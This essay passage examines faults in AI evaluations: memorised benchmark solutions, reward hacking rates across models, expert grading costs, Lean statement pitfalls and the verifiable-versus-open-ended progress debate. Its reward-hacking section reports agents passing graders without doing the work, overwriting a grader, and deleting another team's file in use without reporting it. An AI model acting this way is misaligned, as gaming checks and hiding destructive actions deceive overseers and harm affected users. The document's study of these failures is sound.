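In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI also tested whether models had learned the benchmark's solutions in training. It used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach. For some tasks, every model reproduced the developers' original fix or exact details of the problem statement. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the task and its fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change and the programmer's comment beside it, word for word.

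GPT-5 had the solutions while it asked its questions, so OpenAI used another judge model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. The published examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised the models' scores.

Such knowledge is especially useful when a task is underspecified. For one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which is not explicitly requested in the issue. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1, and it solved the task. An equally good programmer who had never read the release notes would have had to guess the name.

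If OpenAI could have removed this knowledge from GPT-5.2 and changed nothing else, the model would probably have failed the Django task because it didn't know a name it had never been given. The score would no longer depend on memory, but it would still be a poor measure of programming ability. SWE-Bench Pro comes close to a real version of this experiment. When OpenAI recommended the benchmark, it had found far fewer and milder signs of prior exposure in it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. OpenAI's later audit of the benchmark still found the faults described earlier.

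Better instructions wouldn't solve the problem of memorised answers either, because even a perfectly specified task fails on task validity if the agent has memorised the solution. But this mostly affects public benchmarks. A company that builds its evaluation from its own contracts and correspondence has little reason to worry that a model was trained on the answers, but it still has to decide what counts as a good briefing.

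### Agents that satisfy the grader without doing the task

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published rates of this behavior for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios, lists rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

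Differences this large could easily change a ranking. If a grader passed every cheat in those scenarios, cheating could add at most 0.8 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate, but as much as 62.8 points to Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Other tasks offer different opportunities to cheat, so these rates may not apply to contract briefings.

To count cheating, someone first has to decide what legitimate work is. In one of Gray Swan's cases, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. This counts as cheating only if there is a rule that other teams' files are off limits, and the tester has to have thought of that rule.

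Government testers also depend on decisions about what counts as cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. The institute revised its automatic monitor several times to reduce false alarms, checked it against cases that people had identified, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, defines one kind of cheating as using information that the evaluation was not meant to provide and that would not be available in the real setting. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that NIST reported.

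It can be hard to tell whether an agent cheated because the specification was unclear. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests is accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. An agent might read that statement as describing how its work will be checked, or as permission to do whatever passes.

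Better criteria would not prevent some kinds of cheating. If an agent can overwrite the grader, as in SWE-Lancer, the fix is to block its access to the grader. Other cheating exploits a missing criterion. The resulting false pass is a specification failure, and a careless but honest agent could also have caused it.

If every agent were honest, evaluations would still have most of the faults described so far. Narrow tests would still reject working code, and rubrics would still miss requirements nobody had written down. But honesty would make specification easier. The head of purchasing could leave many things unsaid if she knew nobody was looking for gaps in her criteria.

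### The price of environments and expert time

An evaluation of research ability illustrates the time, money and expert grading that such tests can require. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. They allowed six days per question and $3,000 in model credits, of which the agents spent less than half. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

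The reviewers could judge the papers without a long list of criteria because they had spent months on the same questions themselves. They used the ordinary conference headings of quality, clarity, significance and originality. But each review took days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

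This makes expert time the strongest alternative to specification as the main bottleneck. If the head of purchasing had unlimited time, she could read every briefing and wouldn't need to write a rubric. A written standard is largely a way of using her judgment when she isn't there. The bankers who worked on BankerToolBench spent part of their effort on criteria that a judge model can now apply cheaply. In cases like this, calling specification the bottleneck means much the same as calling expert time the bottleneck.

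The two claims differ when more time from the available experts wouldn't help. A hundred experienced buyers working for free wouldn't know about the plan to close the laboratory, and hiring thirty more psychiatrists wouldn't determine which of the three approaches described earlier should count.

Models themselves might eventually provide cheaper labour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports how models performed on work relevant to AI research. One task was to design new evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of these evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Designing a research evaluation is probably harder than drafting a rubric for contract briefings, so models may already be more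 useful for drafting such rubrics.

### Mathematics and the proof checker

Formal mathematics is the clearest case of a field with a settled way of checking work. A mathematician, or a model, writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. Progress has been fast. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, contrasts AI mathematics, whose proofs other people can check independently, with AI systems in general, whose abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to test them. (Taylor runs an AI company and argues for public testing tools with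 formal checks built in.)

Lean can check a proof, but someone still has to state the right theorem. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The familiar rule (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* is therefore false whenever *b* is larger than *a*. A statement that looks right to a mathematician can mean something else in Lean, which will then accept a valid proof of the wrong claim.

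This risk is small for famous conjectures. The statement takes a few lines, mathematicians have studied it for generations, and every attempt at a proof uses the same statement. A BankerToolBench rubric is much longer and applies to only one task. A contract briefing may also depend on facts that were not true last year.

In mathematics, AI has had both clear specifications and a proof checker that applies the rules correctly, is hard to fool, and takes little compute to run. We therefore can't tell from mathematics how much of the progress came from the clear specifications and how much from the checker.

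Even when the correct answers are clear, evaluators still have to decide what kind of success to measure, as Kelly and colleagues' own benchmark shows. Its questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, are easy for people and have undisputed answers. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question. The single-try score is accurate, but it would mislead a company that needs an agent to be right every time.

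### Verifiable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. If they are right, models have improved fastest where success is easy to state and check. We would expect this pattern if the difficulty of specifying success were holding back progress on open-ended tasks.

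Their main evidence is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three co-wrote. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors gave the results overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A second run on one of the papers, with a different model and different software, had nearly all the same weaknesses.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar view from data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. Naam finds that estimates based on benchmarks overstate the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time in practice, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, and argues that the gap is widening. The estimates are partly extrapolations, so some of the gap may come from the forecasting method.

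Two rejected papers show a gap at one moment. They can't show that it is growing, and they don't clearly show that a missing standard caused it. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which rejected them in every one of dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents added caveats to their findings and continued in the same direction. They had a fairly good account of what was wrong but couldn't fix it, so the immediate limit was their ability.

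Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues against the idea that AI is improving only where answers are easy to check. Todd thinks people mistake AI's weaker performance on harder-to-verify work for slower improvement, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on such work. One example is a benchmark that compares models' scores with experts' scores for over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continued, models would match the experts in the first half of 2028. On Harvey's benchmark of legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

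Todd's explanation is that verifiability is a matter of degree. The usual training methods still work when checking is slow, but they take longer, and models carry over some of what they learn from easily checked tasks to tasks that are harder to check. Todd acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

This is better evidence about the direction of progress than two papers can provide, because most of it follows models over time. It is weaker evidence against the importance of specification. Experts wrote the rubrics for Harvey's benchmark and supplied the scores for the philosophy benchmark, so in both cases someone had to say what was good before anyone could measure the improvement. The benchmarks may also leave out the parts of law and philosophy that experts find hardest to judge consistently. Todd also cites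 book sales, which need no rubric. About 20% of books in 2026 were more than a quarter AI-generated, and those books earned about 10% of revenue. But sales depend on price and marketing as well as quality.

The dispute would be easier to settle if successive models did the same kind of open-ended work and equally demanding experts graded it. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation on more papers with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.
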